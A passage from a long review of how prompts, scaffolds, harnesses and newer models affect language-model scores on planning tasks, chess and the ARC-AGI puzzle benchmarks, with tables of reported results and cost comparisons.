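A constant error rate per action can't explain the drop on larger tasks. The small tasks needed between 2 and 16 actions. Even if all of them had needed only 2, a 97.8% success rate would imply about 98.9% accuracy per action, which would still give 64% success on a 40-action plan. Either more blocks made each choice harder, or there was another cause. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the preview version had a limit on reasoning tokens, because its token use levelled off as the tasks became harder. The 23.6% success rate on the larger tasks may therefore partly reflect a token budget that users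 couldn't change.

The result also weakened a theoretical argument by Kambhampati and colleagues, that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", because a model can spend more time on a harder problem by writing more tokens. The critics treated o1 as a new kind of system and still held that earlier models could not plan. This is a fair reading of their evidence, but it means giving up the broader claim that training a language model could not produce the ability to plan.

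They also objected to the price of o1-preview, which cost $42.12 per hundred tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved every task on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, and its plans were guaranteed to be correct.

### New tasks without tools

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared newer models with the best classical planners, and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro. They created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks, and one planner's solutions had more than 1,000 actions.

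Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the domain and problem files in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a short checklist of rules for a valid answer. The plan validator VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. In a second test, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The classical planners score the same in both tests because names don't affect their search.

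| Solver | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 had solved a few of the much smaller *PlanBench* tasks, so its score of zero on the new tasks is partly due to their difficulty. That difficulty also makes the newer models' scores more impressive. Some of their valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

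Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small, and it depends on the choice of domains:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | Gemini recognised the disguised domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile (paint floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
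| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

Without Childsnack, the planner would have led 211 to 201. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models did especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as serving one child after another. Scorpion Maidu was about twice as successful with the rovers. The results support the claim that the best models now rival good planners, but it is too early to rank them overall.

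The last column concerns a possible flaw in the disguise. Gemini's chain of thought showed that it regularly recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, such as Sokoban from a grid with boxes to push. It could then have used what it learned about them in training. If recognition had kept its score up, the disguise should have lowered the score more in the other four domains. But Gemini lost seven tasks overall in each group, out of 104 in the domains it recognised and 141 in the others. It may still have benefited from knowledge of the familiar domains in both tests.

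Disguised names also made Gemini write much longer chains of thought, which sometimes reached the 65,536-token limit. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from that limit.

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal arrangement. Stechly and colleagues had demonstrated this general method to older models with limited success, but Gemini used it without a demonstration.

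Corrêa and colleagues note that a classical planner typically solves a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Their test accepted any valid plan, whatever its length, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

### Thirty blocks or more

In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on Blocksworld tasks that described every block's position in English. When the models wrote the plans themselves, none solved more than 20% of the tasks with 30 blocks.

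This is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro solving 34 of 45 tasks, or even with the older DeepSeek-R1 solving 19, unless most of those tasks were small. The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks. Flash models are the smaller and cheaper members of their families, and English descriptions may be harder to work from than PDDL. Testing Gemini 3 Flash with the prompts from Corrêa and colleagues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the tasks from Jiang and colleagues, would help separate these causes.

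Models did far better when they translated the problem into a file for a planner to solve. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every size up to 100 blocks. On the largest tasks, however, the planner often ran out of time. In those cases, a problem file that perfectly matched the correct one counted as a success, so the score shows accurate translation rather than a finished plan. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model, scored only 30% at 100 blocks, but reached 100% when a scaffold gave it one sentence of the description at a time.

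Even translating a description into a problem file became difficult when a short description stood for a large problem. For example, "10,000 blocks, of which all even-numbered ones are in one stack" needs a file thousands of lines long. Jiang and colleagues solved this by having the model write a Python program that generates the file. With this method, the strongest models stayed accurate at every size in the main tests, which went up to 100 blocks, floors, locations or children.

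### Why the failure went away

The planning failure disappeared mainly because models improved. Given the same tasks and prompts and no tools, GPT-3.5 solved 0, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's gain to its training for reasoning. Tools had produced good results as early as 2023, but models still failed without them. Feedback from a validator barely helped GPT-4 when names in the tasks were disguised.

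The role of prompts is less certain. The critics tried several and found none that worked reliably, but Sel and colleagues' results suggest the critics may have stopped too early. Testing AoT+ with GPT-4.1 on the 360 tasks would show how much of GPT-4.1's gap to GPT-5 a better prompt could close.

The critics' point about guarantees still applies to the newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. A validator can catch such failures with very little computation, so the generate-and-check loop remains useful even with a model that can plan.

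## Why does chess skill depend on how the game is presented?

GPT-4 failed almost completely at a planning task when researchers disguised the names in it, even though the task itself was unchanged. In chess, an even smaller change can matter. In 2023, chat models seemed unable to finish a game without breaking the rules. Then a less advanced OpenAI model played at the level of a good club player when its prompt looked like the record of a game.

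### How players record and rate games

Chess players write a game as a list of numbered moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6 4. Qxf7#". Each number covers one move by White and one by Black. Q, B and N stand for queen, bishop and knight, and a square on its own means a pawn move. An "x" marks a capture and "#" marks checkmate. Portable Game Notation (PGN) adds a header with the players' names, their ratings and the result. The list doesn't show where the pieces are, so anyone who continues it has to work out the position from the moves, as in blindfold chess.

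Elo ratings measure playing strength by results. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%.

### A prompt that looks like a game record

Grant Slatton (2023) first tried GPT-4 at chess with long instructions, descriptions of the board and a chain of thought. He hoped for a rating of about 1,000, but the model lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. He announced that GPT-4 could not play chess. Someone replied that he should drop these aids and give the model little more than a list of moves.

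On 18 September 2023, Slatton reported a very different result with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had just released. It is a completion model, which continues the text it receives, whereas developers train chat models to answer messages. Slatton gave it a PGN header for a game between grandmasters, followed by the moves so far. The model beat the chess engine Stockfish at a reduced level rated around 1,700, lost respectably at a level rated around 2,000, and never produced an illegal move. Slatton estimated its rating at about 1,800 from only a few games, because he was entering Stockfish's moves by hand.

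Nicholas Carlini connected the same model to a chess website so that anyone could play it, and reports in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023) that it made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. The closest it came was caused by a fault in his set-up. Kingside castling is written "O-O" and queenside castling "O-O-O". When an opponent castled kingside, the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the opponent's move instead of answering it. Carlini fixed this by adding a space.

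### Counting illegal moves

Mathieu Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran a much larger test because the early reports rested on few games and different methods. He played four OpenAI models against Stockfish at several reduced levels:

| Model | Type | Games with an illegal output | Estimated Elo, counting those games as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 70 of 439 | 1,696 |
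| GPT-4 | Chat | 30 of 94 | 1,305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 28 of 30 | Too weak to rate |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 51 of 52 | Not estimated |

In the games without illegal outputs, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 38%, which gave it a rating of 1,743. All these ratings depend on rough estimates of how strong Stockfish is at each level.

Only six of the model's 70 illegal outputs were real moves that broke the rules, such as moving a piece that was shielding the king from attack. In 53 games, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the beginning of it. Nearly all of these came when the model was playing Black, usually in a hopeless position, so they resemble resignations. The header in Acher's prompt also gave the result as "1-0", which may have made that output more likely. In the other 11 games, the model started a comment or promoted a pawn without naming the new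 piece.

The model could therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on whether one counts moves or games. An illegal output ended 16% of its games, but illegal outputs were only 0.3% of its 23,066 moves. The six real violations come to about one in 3,800 moves, so it isn't surprising that Carlini saw none in a few thousand.

GPT-4's illegal outputs were nearly all real moves, and it made them more than twenty times as often. Acher concluded that training for chat had made GPT worse at chess. However, he also gave his chat models the game as a series of messages with one move in each, instead of as a game record. He had tried the game record with them, but they tended to reply with explanations instead of moves. His comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of chat training from that of the prompt.

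When Acher raised the temperature (how randomly the software picks tokens) from 0 to 0.8, the completion model's rating fell from 1,742 to 1,519. But replacing the world championship header with one for an ordinary tournament made no significant difference.

### Predicting moves and trying to win

A completion model continues a game record with a likely next move, which is not always a good one. Carlini showed this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model, playing Black, brought out its own king, which is one of the worst replies available but one that human players often make.

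Carlini also tested the model on chess puzzles taken from real games. Since the model needed a full game record, he gave it either the actual moves or an implausible but legal sequence that led to the same position. With the implausible sequence, it solved only about half as many puzzles. An ordinary chess engine would do equally well in both cases, because the position is the same.

He suggested that the strange moves might have led the model to predict the play of weaker players, or that it might have failed to track the position. Acher's results give some support to the first explanation. He started 73 games with ten random moves, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made an illegal move in only two of them. A model that failed to track the position would probably have made illegal moves more often. Acher did not estimate the model's strength in these games, because the random moves usually left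 one side far ahead.

### Dynomight's experiments

In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (November 2024), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight had 13 models each play Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the models ranged from a small Llama model to OpenAI's, and all received the same prompt. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. If an OpenAI model failed to give a legal move in ten tries, Dynomight played a random legal move for it, so trouble with the rules counted as weak play in the results.

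A week later, Dynomight published a second set of experiments, in which GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes the two changes to the prompt that helped most:

1. The prompt included three examples of a game position and a legal reply.
2. The model had to repeat all the moves so far before it added its own.

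The second change puts the whole game record directly before the new move, so a chat model does much the same task as a completion model. It also gives the model more computation before it chooses a move. Asking the model to write an equally long but irrelevant text before each move would help separate these two effects.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Several explanations were in circulation by then, and they lead to different predictions:

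| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chat format hides the skill | A chat model should play well if its prompt leads it to continue a game record | GPT-4o did |
| Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, destroys the skill | No prompt should bring it back, and untuned models should play much better in every family | GPT-4o recovered, and the gap was much smaller in other families |
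| Some models saw more chess in training | Models that saw little should play badly in any format | No model from another developer had played well by November 2024 |
| OpenAI secretly connected the model to a chess engine | It should not break the rules, and only the position should matter | It did break the rules, and its skill depended on the earlier moves |

The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is itself tuned to follow instructions, which is another problem for the simple claim that instruction tuning damages chess skill. Any damage would have to come from training for chat in particular.

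According to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted by Willison, GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1,800 or higher. Adam Karvonen, who has trained small language models on chess games, guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen a similar collection. That would also help explain why its moves resemble those of a player at about that level.

The chat format and the training data together explain more than either does alone. The older text-davinci-003 is also a completion model, but it broke the rules in nearly every game, so the completion format is not enough by itself. GPT-4 had seen plenty of good games, but it did not play like the people in them when Acher used a chat prompt. Dynomight also suggested that the network's design might matter, or that chess competes with other kinds of training data. Outsiders can't test either idea without knowing how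 OpenAI built and trained its models.

### The same games in two formats

Besides rewriting the prompt, testers can elicit more from a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Evaluators sometimes treat the resulting score as roughly the most that anyone could get from the model at a similar cost. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a project from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, tested this assumption with gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that had done so badly in Acher's games.

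The researchers stopped recorded games at random points and asked the model for the next move. In one format, a single message listed all the moves so far. In the other, the moves alternated between user and model messages, as if the two were playing by chat. Both formats contain the same information, and a human reader would only have to skip a few lines to follow the game.

Before fine-tuning, prompts that reliably produced chess moves gave illegal ones between about 5% and slightly more than 25% of the time. Small changes to the instructions had large and unexpected effects. Reminding the model of the task after the list of moves helped a great deal, while including examples of correctly written moves made the results much worse. Dynomight's examples had helped GPT-4o, but they paired a game with a reply, while these examples showed only isolated moves.

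The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model on good moves in each format. The copies trained on the single list became very similar, whatever their original instructions, and often chose the same move. The copies trained on alternating messages also improved, but settled at a clearly higher rate of illegal moves. None of the fine-tuned copies made illegal moves as rarely as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made them in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black without any extra training.

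The model scored higher after fine-tuning on games written as a single list than on the same games written as alternating messages. Someone who used only alternating messages would have seen the score level off and might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. A fine-tuned score, like a score from a prompt, is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Readers of the study objected that its title claimed too much. More training examples might have closed the gap, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may change a model only slightly. The effect could also be specific to GPT-3.5, which had probably seen an enormous number of games in one notation. Dynomight read a post by an OpenAI employee as saying that fine-tuning on about 100 examples had raised the chat model to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If that is right, a different fine-tuning run got more from the same model.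 That would weaken the idea that fine-tuning cannot overcome a bad format, but it would support the warning against treating one run's result as an upper limit.

### Code that rejects illegal moves

A scaffold can deal with illegal moves without changing the prompt format or the weights. In 2025, the competition platform Kaggle held a chess contest in which language models received the game as text, had no tools, and had no program checking their moves in advance, according to the news site Chessdom. Illegal moves accounted for 78% of losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, according to *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026). The model might have lost some of those games anyway, so legal moves would not necessarily have saved them all.

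Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program to prevent illegal moves. During play, the scaffold runs a generate-and-check loop like the one for planning. If a proposed move fails the program's legality check, the scaffold prompts the model again with a warning that the move was illegal.

The model wrote this checking program by trial and error. The scaffold ran each version in up to ten games at once and stopped a game at the first illegal move. It then gave the model up to five of the failures, with error messages, to help it revise the code. The researchers removed the game software's usual list of legal moves, since the program could otherwise have copied it. Chess took 64 rounds of revision, compared with an average of 14.5 across the games in the study. In new test games, all the moves the finished program allowed were legal.

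This test counts illegal moves that the program allows, but not legal moves that it wrongly rejects. The program could therefore get a perfect score even if it got a rule wrong, for example by never allowing castling.

The result still shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash could write much of the rulebook as code when given feedback, although it often broke the same rules in play. The Qwen models in the polynomial experiment had a similar problem.

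With such programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. Those figures combine 16 two-player games, so they don't show how much Flash improved at chess. A legality check also can't distinguish a strong move from a blunder.

### Chess in 2026

Recent results suggest that general-purpose language models are still weak chess players. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. A small model, Qwen3-8B, improved substantially after fine-tuning on chess and came close to much larger reasoning models.

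On these figures, all 13 models were weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been in 2023, but the tests used different prompts and opponents. The models in a conference paper are also usually at least several months old when it appears, so the newest models may play considerably better.

Public leaderboards are hard to compare with these studies because they present the game in their own ways. *LLM Chess* rates models by their games against a random player and against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. According to its notes, Elo ratings from different groups of players are not comparable. In an early description of the project, its developer, Maxim Saplin, wrote that the models received no move history and wondered whether the full record would help. A test without that history leaves out the format in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. A low rating on such a test could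 reflect poor chess or difficulty with an unfamiliar way of showing the board.

Even the best result from 2023 is far below the level of a chess engine. Acher puts full-strength Stockfish above 3,500 Elo, well beyond any human player, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1,750. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this large, the language model would score about one point in 24,000 games against Stockfish.

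## Did spatial puzzles fall to better set-ups or better models?

A language model that plays chess can draw on the records of countless human games. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to make that kind of experience useless. Each puzzle, called a task, contains a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this made-up task, digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

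```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
0 3 0    0 0 0     5 0 0    0 0 0     4 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  0 0 0     0 0 2 →  0 0 0     0 0 7 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0     0 0 0    5 0 2     6 0 0    ? ? ?
```

The first example fits the rule "turn the grid upside down". The second rules it out, because flipping would have left the 2 in the middle row. "Coloured cells fall to the bottom" fits both. In the test, the 4 and the 6 share a column, which happens in neither example. If cells stack like solid objects, the left column of the answer is 0, 4, 6 from the top. If every cell has to end in the bottom row, one of the two overwrites the other. Both versions fit the examples, so the solver has to judge which one the designer intended.

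Chollet published ARC in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the tasks require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help, and it comes with only a handful of examples, too few to train on in the usual way. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the official tests and has since released two harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The foundation keeps some tasks unpublished. Most official scores come from a "semi-private" set, which only the companies whose models take the test could see.

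### Eight thousand programs for one puzzle

Ordinary language models did badly on the first version. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0, GPT-4 scored close to 0 and GPT-4o reached 5%. ARC Prize explained the low scores by comparing a language model to a store of small programs learned from human text. In this comparison, a prompt retrieves and runs one program, so the model can't adapt to a rule it has never seen.

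Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, got ten times that score from the same model. His method treats each task as a programming problem:

1. The prompt shows GPT-4o the grids as images and as text, along with solved tasks that demonstrate careful step-by-step reasoning.
2. GPT-4o writes a Python program that might implement the rule. It does this about 8,000 times per task.
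3. The scaffold runs every program on the example grids and compares the results with the correct outputs.
4. GPT-4o revises some of the programs after seeing how they did.
5. The scaffold selects among the programs according to how well they reproduce the examples, and runs its choice on the test grid.

If each try at writing a program succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N programs is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If GPT-4o wrote a correct program for some task only once in 1,000 tries, that chance would be 87% for 2,048 programs and 99.97% for 8,000. The search can therefore turn a tiny success rate into a high score, as long as there is a way to identify the correct program.

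The example grids served this purpose, but they are a weaker check than a plan validator because a program can reproduce every example and still fail the test. Both readings of the falling-cells rule, for instance, would match all the example grids.

GPT-4o's weights stayed the same, so the set-up accounts for nearly all of the gain from 5% to 50%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the 50% comes from public tasks, which GPT-4o may have seen in training, and the 5% may come from a different set. ARC Prize reports 43% for Greenblatt's method with 2,048 programs per task. The scaffold also reflected some knowledge of the benchmark. According to his post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Greenblatt spent about six days on it and adjusted his prompts and text grids by testing them on ARC's training tasks. None of this told GPT-4o the rule for a new task.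 The model still had to write the correct programs, which is hard to explain if it could only recall rules it already knew.

Newer models no longer needed the search. *ARC-AGI-3* credits this to training for reasoning, first with OpenAI's o1 and o3. It also reports that in March 2026 the latest models without such reasoning still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize gives models no tools on these tests by default, so this score was for the model alone.

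### Twenty-nine answers and three judges

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task. People need about five minutes per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. Each task was solved by at least two people within the two guesses a solver is allowed. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%.

Nine months later, an independent researcher held the highest verified score, 72.9%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the scaffold, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 answers for each test grid. They work from text for eight of these and from a picture of the grids for ten, and they write a program for the other eleven. If the first few answers agree, the scaffold stops early to save money. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the answers, with the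 reasoning behind them, and pick the two most likely to be correct. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two answers with the most points become the guesses.

The official leaderboard at the time listed these results:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 |
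| Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high reasoning | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

GPT-5.2 is the best baseline because it wrote 21 of the 29 answers and did all the judging. It scored 52.9% on its own. By that measure, newer models account for about 50 of the 70 points gained since o3, and Land's system for the other 20, at about 20 times the cost per task. Those 20 points include whatever Gemini and Opus added, so the scaffold would have added fewer with GPT-5.2 alone. Land's summary attributes Gemini 3 Pro's 54.0% to the model alone, but his table lists it as the result of Poetiq's scaffold.

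Higher spending alone didn't produce such a gain. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored 1.3 points higher. Land's price is also inflated because failed requests to OpenAI's servers led to many paid retries. His own run on the public tasks cost $19.69 per task and scored 76.1%.

That public run also gives some idea of which part of the scaffold helped. The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids. Taking the two most common answers would have solved 120, or 72%. The judges added seven by picking a correct answer that most attempts had missed, and one by combining parts of several wrong answers. Most of the scaffold's advantage over a single model therefore probably came from making many varied attempts. This is a rough inference, because the 52.9% for GPT-5.2 comes from the semi-private tasks and Land ran his system only once on each set.

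In one of the seven rescued cases, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and one was right. The attempts stamped a pattern onto the grid in the same way but differed on what happens where the pattern crosses the edge. The judges used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. They did worse on a task whose examples show water flowing downwards and whose test adds walls. A few attempts handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them as outliers.

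Land chose the number and mix of attempts by testing on the public tasks, and he warned the judges in their prompt that test grids often introduce something new. Both choices used general knowledge of the benchmark. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result much, since the score fell by only about three points on the unpublished tasks, where the models also had to write programs without seeing them run. The same system scored 94.5% on unpublished tasks from ARC-AGI-1, a version of the benchmark he had not used when designing it.

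He also found that detailed instructions lowered scores on the hardest tasks. Telling a model to identify the objects, describe the change and then apply it made its attempts more alike. The best prompts gave the task, a sentence of context and a request to explain the answer. These were informal comparisons during development, but they fit the trend towards looser prompts for reasoning models.

### Better reasoning or more practice?

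Within months, single models overtook Land's system without depending on a panel of judges or dozens of attempts. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the OpenAI model, scored above 90% on the first two versions of ARC at a very low cost per task.

ARC Prize suspects that part of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-like tasks, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of such tasks, a model would need little adaptation to solve most of ARC's unpublished ones. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt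 mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but not how much. The public tasks and their colours had been online since 2019, so it could have learned the code from ordinary web text. If developers did train on large numbers of lookalike puzzles, the high scores still reflect improvements in the models' weights, but they are weaker evidence of the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

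### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the example pairs with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and in later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier.

Each level's score compares the model's number of moves with that of a typical successful person. If the person needs h moves and the model needs a, the score is (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 1, so a model that takes twice as many moves earns 25%. Official testers stop a model after about five times the human number, when completing the level would earn only 4%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. A total of 25% could therefore mean that a model won every game with twice as many moves as the person, or that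 it won only a quarter of the games but matched the person's number of moves in those.

An April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

These scores came from a plain set-up in which the prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its reply would be carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize excluded purpose-built scaffolds because it wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. It had paid researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. A scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but on another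 game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

The foundation concluded that success with such scaffolds does not carry over from games the researchers have seen to ones they haven't. Its example doesn't support this well, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the scaffold apparently did carry over to one new game, though not to another. The result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid moves, so an inability to do either doesn't explain its score of zero on TR87 without the scaffold.

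In the same plain set-up, scores rose quickly with newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and in July Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but one private test with different games isn't enough to show that such training happened.

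### Why two harnesses gave GPT-6 Astra different scores

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official set-up had held its model back. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model could see the game but not its earlier reasoning. OpenAI turned on two general settings. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old parts of the conversation when they grew too long instead of cutting them off. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3%.

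*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold rather than the threefold rise in the title, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. OpenAI has no access to the unpublished games, so it presumably used the public set.

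Chollet accepted much of the objection. He ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them and testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's features for preserving hidden reasoning and compacting long conversations. Neither harness lets the model run code.

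ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The costs here are averages per game, found by dividing the cost of each run by the 55 games in the semi-private set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost per game | Provider Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
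| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each column. At maximum effort in both columns, the difference is 36 points. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort, so higher spending can't explain the gain. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

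In the last row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from keeping and compressing the history of the game, though ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. Its policy is to run each test only once, and "none" beat "low" by 18 points in the Standard column, so small differences in the table mean little.

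ARC Prize regards the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. Using the same interface is a sound basis for comparing models, but the Standard harness is less fair for comparing models with people. Human players had no scratchpad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking, while a model lost any idea it didn't write down.

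The mistake to avoid is comparing across conditions. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores differ in both the model and the set-up. As with CORE-Bench, all four combinations are available:

| Model | Reasoning discarded, own notes kept | Reasoning kept, history compacted |
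|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Moving from Sol to Astra added about 55 points in one column and 62 in the other, while changing the set-up added about 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The newer model made the larger difference, though the 38.3% figure is less certain than the rest. OpenAI had built both features for general use, so the set-up contained no knowledge of the games, but the company chose to turn them on after seeing a low score.

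### Perfect scores on the public games

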